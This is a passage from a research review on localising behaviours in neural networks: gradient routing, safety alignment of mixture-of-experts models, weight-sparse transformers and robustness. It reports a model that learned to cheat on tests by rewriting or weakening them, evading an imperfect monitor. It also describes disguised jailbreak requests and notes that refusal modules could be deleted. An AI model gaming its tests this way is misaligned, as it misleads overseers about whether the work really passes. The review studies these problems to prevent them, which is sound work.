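In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied routing after pretraining, to models that learn to cheat for reward. They trained Qwen3 8B on arithmetic puzzles that required it to write both a solution and the code that tests it. A monitor could detect when the model replaced the test with one that always passes, but it missed the other forms of cheating.

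When the researchers penalised the cheating that the monitor detected, the model instead learned to delete a rule from the test, in about 26 percent of attempts. With routing, attempts flagged by the monitor updated only a removable set of added neurons. The model cheated in up to 38 percent of attempts during training. After the researchers removed those neurons, it almost never cheated, and it honestly solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. Without routing, the model still cheated in about 22 percent of attempts after they removed the same neurons.

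Absorption may not be the reason. The model never used the undetected forms of cheating, probably because the detected form already earned full reward. In smaller models that did use undetected forms, removing the neurons suppressed those too, but Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak. Shilov and colleagues had found that unlabelled Spanish mainly changed the weights reserved for Spanish, but Ward and colleagues saw no such clear separation in exploratory tests.

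Models trained with routing often performed worse on the intended task than models trained with penalties. Honest attempts update both the permanent and the removable neurons, so deleting the removable ones can erase useful skills along with the cheating.

### Do experts specialise?

Many language models already have a modular structure. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several subnetworks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The design does not require each expert to do a distinct job, and Roland and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary routers do not reliably separate subjects. *Routing in Gradient Space* (2026) distinguishes specialisation from balanced use, since a router can use all experts equally without giving them different functions. Its proposed router groups examples that call for compatible weight changes. This improved accuracy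 in fine-tuning for English text classification, the only setting tested.

Where safety behaviour is concentrated in a few experts, a model can lose it if those experts change or stop receiving the relevant inputs. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary safety training can add to this problem. They fine-tuned all the weights of OLMoE, a model with 64 experts per layer, until it gave harmless responses to 99 to 100 percent of harmful requests disguised to avoid refusal. When they then forced the tokens through the experts used before fine-tuning, the rate fell to between 54 and 61 percent. Much of the apparent improvement had come from sending the requests to different experts, and the original experts could still produce harmful answers.

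Their alternative, RASA, looks for experts that are more active when a disguised request succeeds than when the model refuses the plain version. It then alternates between training only those experts to refuse, with the router fixed, and training the router to send disguised requests along the same routes as plain ones. When the original routing was restored, OLMoE still gave harmless responses 94 to 96 percent of the time.

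The table shows results after training on three kinds of disguise. All figures are percentages.

| Test | OLMoE, before | OLMoE, after | Qwen3 30B, before | Qwen3 30B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to disguised requests | 10–47 | 98–100 | 4–9 | 100 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 38 | 42 | 74 | 81 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 62 | 71 | 94 | 92 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 25 | 27 | 49 | 50 |
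| Refusals of harmless prompts | 17 | 24 | 5 | 24 |

The training included no general material, so Liang and colleagues do not consider the higher scores a real gain in ability. Qwen3 kept its capabilities but refused harmless prompts almost five times as often. RASA also left a weakness in longer conversations. About half of the attacks that adapted over several turns succeeded, even against a version designed for such conversations.

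These results do not show that the selected experts are safety modules. An expert trained to produce refusals can still serve other functions, and the extra refusals suggest that the training also affected responses to ordinary requests. Better evidence would be a double dissociation, in which removing these experts impairs refusals but not mathematics, and removing other experts impairs mathematics but not refusals.

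### Easier to remove, easier to lose

Liang and colleagues also tested how much of the new behaviour depended on the experts they had trained, which made up about 10 to 15 percent of the total. Resetting only those experts to their old weights cut the rate of harmless responses from 100 to 31 percent, while resetting an equal number of random experts left it at 92 percent. Copying the trained experts into the original model raised its rate from 10 to 74 percent. Engineers who know where a behaviour is located can inspect it, repair it and move it to another copy of the model, but damage to a small part of the network can also remove much of it.

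Keeping several copies of a function reduces that risk. If each module independently has a 10 percent chance of failing, adding a second copy lowers the function's chance of failing from 10 percent to 1 percent. Béna and Goodman describe modularity combined with redundancy as an extremely robust way to organise a system. However, the copies take up capacity and, like backup attention heads, make the function harder to correct or remove.

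Whether a function should be isolated in one module therefore depends on what it does. A dangerous capability should be isolated, so that a developer can delete it before releasing the model. Someone who obtains the weights would then have to train the capability back in. Isolating refusals would make misuse easier, because the same person could delete the module that produces them.

### Capabilities that other tasks need

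Some capabilities are hard to separate because the model can learn much of what they require from other tasks. Researchers can estimate how much by filtering the training data. Roland and colleagues trained a model on children's stories, leaving out one category, "A Deadline or Time Limit". The model still predicted stories in that category as well as an ordinary model that had completed 65 percent of its training. Their modular method gave a similar figure, 61 percent. Most of the ability evidently came from general knowledge of language and stories, which no method could remove without making the model worse at other stories too.

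With real text, the figure for filtered models fell as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general language, while larger ones learn more about specific subjects. Specialised knowledge may therefore be easier to isolate in larger models, at least up to the 5 billion parameters they tested.

Dangerous knowledge is a harder case because it overlaps with useful knowledge. Cloud and colleagues point out that general biology includes much of what someone would need to make a biological weapon. A separate module could hold the more specialised knowledge, but removing the general biology would also make the model worse at legitimate work.

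Refusal is also hard to separate into a module, because it relies on the same understanding of a request as a helpful answer does. Even if engineers isolated the step that produces a refusal, the resulting module would still depend on representations that the rest of the model uses. Later training that changed those representations could break the module without changing its weights.

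## Sparse weights and features with less overlap

Modules separate functions in large blocks, while weight sparsity removes most of the individual connections in a network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models this way in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They wanted models that people could understand, but the models could also help show whether less sharing makes a network more robust.

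### Training with few connections

The models resemble GPT-2 and learn to predict Python code. Most have eight layers and pass information between them in a vector of 2,048 numbers, each called a channel. After every training step, the algorithm keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It starts with all the weights and gradually reduces the number it keeps, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again, because the algorithm still calculates an update for it and keeps the result if it is large enough.

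A neuron with so few connections can't spread a concept over many channels or pick up faint traces of many unrelated features. In an informal post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says the main advantage of weight sparsity is certainty that there are no interference weights, which are connections between features that arise only because the features share dimensions. This assumes that the model's neurons and channels are its features. The models' activations are also somewhat sparse, with about a quarter nonzero at each point, so weight sparsity may not be the only cause of the results.

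### Smaller circuits, and what they cost

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, a pruning algorithm searches for the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15, which means giving the correct token a probability of about 86 percent. The algorithm learns which nodes to keep. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a block reads or writes one channel. Removed nodes are fixed at their average activation on the training text. A circuit's size is the number of edges, or nonzero weights, between its nodes.

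The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on the training text. When the researchers removed a circuit and left the rest of the sparse model intact, performance on the circuit's task collapsed.

Among models with the same total number of weights, those with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but predicted code less well. This trade-off between capability and circuit size holds at a fixed model size, but making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improved prediction and shrank the circuits. A wider model has more places to put its connections, and each neuron needs fewer of them.

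So far this method works only for small models. Gao and colleagues struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar capability, partly because graphics processors multiply whole blocks of numbers efficiently but handle scattered nonzero weights poorly. Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable dense ones.

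### A circuit that closes a string

Python programmers can put text between single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. One sparse model produces the matching closing mark using 12 nodes and 9 edges.

In the first MLP block, one neuron is positive on either kind of opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. The copied value makes the matching closing mark more likely.

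Even this circuit shares some of its parts. The task uses nine of the 41 connections that the circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have to the rest of the network, and some of the circuit's nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a small amount of superposition may help even a sparse model.

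### Linking sparse models to dense ones

To study existing models, the team trained sparse models alongside a dense one and connected them with "bridges". Before each attention and MLP block, one map converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another converts them back. During training, the team also ran text partway through one model and the rest of the way through the other, and penalised any difference from the dense model's usual output.

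The researchers gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, then changed one channel in the sparse model to the value it would have for a single quotation mark. Carrying this change across the bridge made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary.

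Another method needs less new training because it starts from a trained dense model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each weight matrix W by a product of two sparse matrices, AB. They applied this to all the attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small and compared the result with a sparse model trained from scratch, with 26.8 million nonzero weights in each. After fine-tuning, the factored model had a loss of 3.44, and the model trained from scratch had a loss of 3.45. The factored model needed 20.6 million tokens of text instead of 2.9 billion, but the smaller figure excludes the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

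Bridges and factoring make a dense model easier to study but don't reduce the overlap between its features. A factored model that closely reproduces the dense model's outputs will probably also make many of the same mistakes under attack.

### Readable circuits can be wrong

A small circuit is useful only if the full model works the same way. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiments on three tasks in ordinary English. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, though the advantage was less consistent on a task about question marks. But the pruning algorithm could also find circuits for things the model didn't do.

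Pruning never changes a weight, but it can create a new behaviour because choosing which of thousands of nodes to remove is itself a kind of training. One test used a rule that a language model would have no reason to learn. After the opening of a sentence about a person, the "correct" next word was "is" if the person had a male name and "when" if the name was female. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed this rule with more than 95 percent accuracy, compared with about ten nodes for a circuit that chose between "he" and "she".

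Pruning can also produce a circuit that misrepresents how the full model does a task. Drori used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged ...", where the next word should be the pronoun for the first person. The two people always had different genders in the pruning examples, so a circuit could succeed by using the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model must have used something like the first rule, because it gave the right pronoun 81 percent of the time when both people had the same gender. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, and many of these produced a circuit that was almost always wrong on same-gender sentences.

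Individual nodes could also change their meaning, as with one that detected questions in the pruned circuit but not in the full model. Layer normalisation was part of the problem. Pruning makes the activations smaller, and layer normalisation then rescales them, which amplifies whatever signal remains. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger. They worked better on new sentences in a large model but worse in a smaller one.

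As Drori acknowledges, these results count against the pruning method but provide little evidence about sparse training itself. They also come from a version of pruning that sets removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average activations. Drori thinks using averages may give more faithful circuits, although the circuit for pronouns would then need about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits fail the strictest tests of faithfulness. The problem also occurs outside sparse models. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that another popular method can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gives the same answers.

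Other tests removed the circuits to see whether the models depended on them. In the comparison by Yan and colleagues, removing the sparse model's circuits did little harm on two of four tasks, and sometimes improved performance. This is weak evidence against Gao and colleagues' models, because the sparse model was a rival to Yan and colleagues' own method, had no activation sparsity and had only about 68 percent of its weights set to zero. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) examined 16 predictions about simple stories. With 20 neurons per circuit, 14 of the 16 circuits reproduced at least 95 percent of the full model's probability for the right word. Removing the circuit cut that probability at least fivefold in only 11 cases, apparently because the model sometimes had other routes to the same word.

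### What single weights do

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) used no pruning. They set one nonzero weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most. Another language model then proposed short rules for when each weight mattered, such as "the word follows a quotation mark".

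To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. This had to restore at least 75 percent of the performance lost by removing the weight entirely. Keeping the weight only where the rule did not apply had to restore no more than 25 percent. The rule also had to apply to no more than half the text, since a rule that always applied would pass automatically. The last column of the table counts only weights whose rule worked reliably on ten new samples of text.

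| Model | Rule works on the original text (%) | Rule works reliably on new text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 0.4 |

Drori's two models are the best comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Sparse training made a weight about six times as likely to have a simple, reliable description. A weight that matters in only one kind of context probably serves fewer functions, so this is indirect evidence of less sharing. But at least 85 percent of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had no such description, and the study covered only MLP layers.

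### An attack on a readable circuit

None of this shows that a sparse model is harder to fool. Gao and colleagues describe one relevant circuit, which determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages these marks over all the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.15. One opening bracket in ten tokens gives an average of 0.1, and two give 0.2, so the circuit gets both cases right. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens without any new opening brackets, the average falls to 0.05 and the circuit closes only one bracket. The researchers found that long lists caused the same error in the full model. They also made the model close a simple list with two brackets instead of one by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list.

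Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar capability. The weakness comes from averaging where the task requires counting, and removing overlap between features wouldn't correct it. But the sparse circuit made the weakness easy to find, which could help engineers repair it.

### Features with one meaning, tested under noise

More direct evidence on robustness comes from image models. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary features with monosemantic ones, meaning neurons that each respond to a single concept. They obtained the monosemantic features either by applying a sparse autoencoder to a trained network or by using non-negative contrastive learning. The latter trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image while preventing any output from being negative, so that most outputs are zero.

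They kept these features fixed and trained a linear classifier on them with a chosen share of the labels wrong. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

| Wrong training labels (%) | Ordinary features (%) | Sparse autoencoder (%) | Non-negative training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.8 | 66.2 | 66.7 |
| 50 | 56.4 | 59.7 | 62.3 |
| 90 | 34.4 | 45.9 | 48.1 |

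Learning was still possible with 90 percent of the labels wrong because the errors were spread evenly over the other 99 classes, so the right label was about 11 times as common as any particular wrong one. Monosemantic features barely lowered accuracy when the labels were correct and raised it by as much as 13.7 points when some were wrong. On CIFAR-100 the gains were smaller, up to 9.2 points, and non-negative training lowered accuracy by 1.7 points when all the labels were correct. Monosemantic features also did better when the researchers added random noise to the test images, and the advantage grew with the amount of noise.

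The pattern was similar when they fine-tuned the whole network. With only 10 percent of the training images, keeping the features non-negative raised accuracy on new images by 3.9 points but lowered it on the training images. When many of the labels were wrong, this constraint raised accuracy by up to 11.9 points.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 7B Chat on two harmless datasets, using both ordinary LoRA and LoRA with non-negative constraints. An automatic judge gave the original model an average harm score of 4.83, where lower is safer. After training on film reviews, the score was 7.90 with ordinary LoRA and 3.53 with the constraints. After training on general instructions, the scores were almost equal, at 6.12 and 6.04. The constrained models performed slightly better on the new tasks. The researchers measured how often activations inside the LoRA addition were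 zero but did not measure whether the model's features overlapped less, so this is only weak evidence that reducing overlap protects safety.

The improvement in the image results, too, might not come from less overlap. Monosemantic features differ from ordinary ones in other ways, including how many are active at once, and a classifier whose inputs are mostly zeros has less opportunity to memorise wrong labels.

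Their toy experiment controls the overlap more directly. A network compressed 40 features into 20 dimensions, either by keeping only 20 features or by packing in more so that they overlapped. Packing in more features improved accuracy without noise but reduced it when inputs were noisy or labels were wrong. Superposition therefore traded robustness for capability in this small network.

The accompanying proof is less convincing. It compares storing one feature, x₁, with storing the difference x₁ − x₂, when the correct label depends on which feature is larger. Zhang and colleagues prove that the difference separates the two classes better when the labels are correct, but worse when between a quarter and half of them are wrong. They measure separation as the distance between the class averages divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Doubling every value halves this measure but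 doesn't change what a linear classifier can do. Except in ties, the sign of x₁ − x₂ gives the correct label, and with enough data a classifier could still learn this if a minority of the labels were wrong.

Their main experiments also didn't include adversarial attacks, and resistance to random noise doesn't guarantee resistance to changes that an attacker has chosen.

### When compression helps and when it harms

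Research on compression does test adversarial attacks, and its results are a reason for caution. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, studied networks in which a few neurons, or a few directions in each layer, account for most of the total size of the weights. Such networks are useful because engineers can remove the other neurons or directions with little loss of accuracy.

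Let F be the overall size of a weight matrix, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared weights. If k perpendicular directions share this size equally and the others have none, the matrix stretches an input along each of the k directions by a factor of

F/√k

With 100 directions the factor is F/10, and with four it is F/2. A small change to the input along one of the four remaining directions is therefore amplified five times as much as it would be with 100. An attacker can find these sensitive directions, and the effect can multiply from layer to layer if the directions line up. Barsbey and colleagues derive a general upper limit on a network's sensitivity that similarly rises as fewer neurons or directions dominate.

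They report that experiments with several datasets and types of network confirmed the prediction. The weakness remained after adversarial training and after they adapted a network to a new task. It also contributed to universal adversarial examples, in which one change fools a network on many inputs.

The weakness appears when training concentrates the weights in a few directions. Deleting the weak directions afterwards doesn't cause it, because that leaves the strongest stretch unchanged. The formula also assumes that F stays the same. Sensitivity alone doesn't determine whether an attack succeeds, because an attacker would gain nothing if the distance between classes grew by the same factor as the sensitivity.

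Barsbey and colleagues describe work by Feng and colleagues (2025) in which moderate sparsity made networks more robust, but excessive sparsity made them fragile again because the weights stretched some directions much more than others.

A single neuron shows why both effects are plausible. Suppose it adds 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01, and an attacker can change every input by 0.05, which moves the sum by up to 0.05. If 80 of the inputs carry little useful information, removing them reduces the attack's effect to 0.01 and loses little signal. But if all 100 are useful, removing 80 loses most of the signal, and training may raise the remaining weights to 0.05 to restore it. The attack can then move the sum by 0.05 again, and random noise has more than twice its original effect because it averages out over fewer inputs.

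These results don't apply directly to Gao and colleagues' models. Compressing a layer into a few directions leaves less room for its features, which tends to make them overlap more. Gao and colleagues remove scattered connections and can make the model wider, which gives the features more room. Both kinds of network are "sparse" in some sense, but we have no reason to expect them to be equally robust.

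### The missing experiment

None of these studies measured circuit size, capability and robustness in the same models. Gao and colleagues measured circuit size and capability, and attacked one circuit by hand. Zhang and colleagues compared accuracy with resistance to noise, and Barsbey and colleagues compared compressibility with resistance to attacks, but neither measured circuits.

A suitable experiment would train transformers with various widths and numbers of nonzero weights, using several random seeds for each combination, and compare the robustness of sparse and dense models that predict text equally well. If the models weren't matched this way, one might seem robust only because it had learned less. Other researchers could start with the sparse models that Gao and colleagues have released.

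Measuring circuit size would require a stricter test than pruning loss alone. Each circuit should make the same predictions as the full model, including the same mistakes, on kinds of examples that the pruning algorithm never used. Researchers would also need to measure how much the circuits for different tasks overlap, since a model could have small circuits that all use the same few neurons.

They could then test each kind of robustness separately. For adversarial inputs, they could rename variables or add comments that leave the right answer unchanged, and search for the edits that harm performance most. For further training, they could teach the model one new task and measure how much worse it gets at the others. For removal, they could delete nodes at random and then delete the most important ones. Sparse models might do better on the first two tests and worse on the third, because a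 small circuit has fewer nodes that can take over for the deleted ones.

A difference in robustness between sparse and dense models wouldn't show that overlap was responsible, because sparse training also changes the size of the weights and the number of active neurons. One control would apply the same limit in every model to how much each layer can stretch its input. Another would narrow the layers while keeping the number of nonzero weights and the activation sparsity fixed, which should force features closer together. If robustness fell as overlap rose, with capability held equal, superposition would be the likely cause. If two tasks kept failing together no matter how wide the model was, the model would more likely be using the same computation for both.
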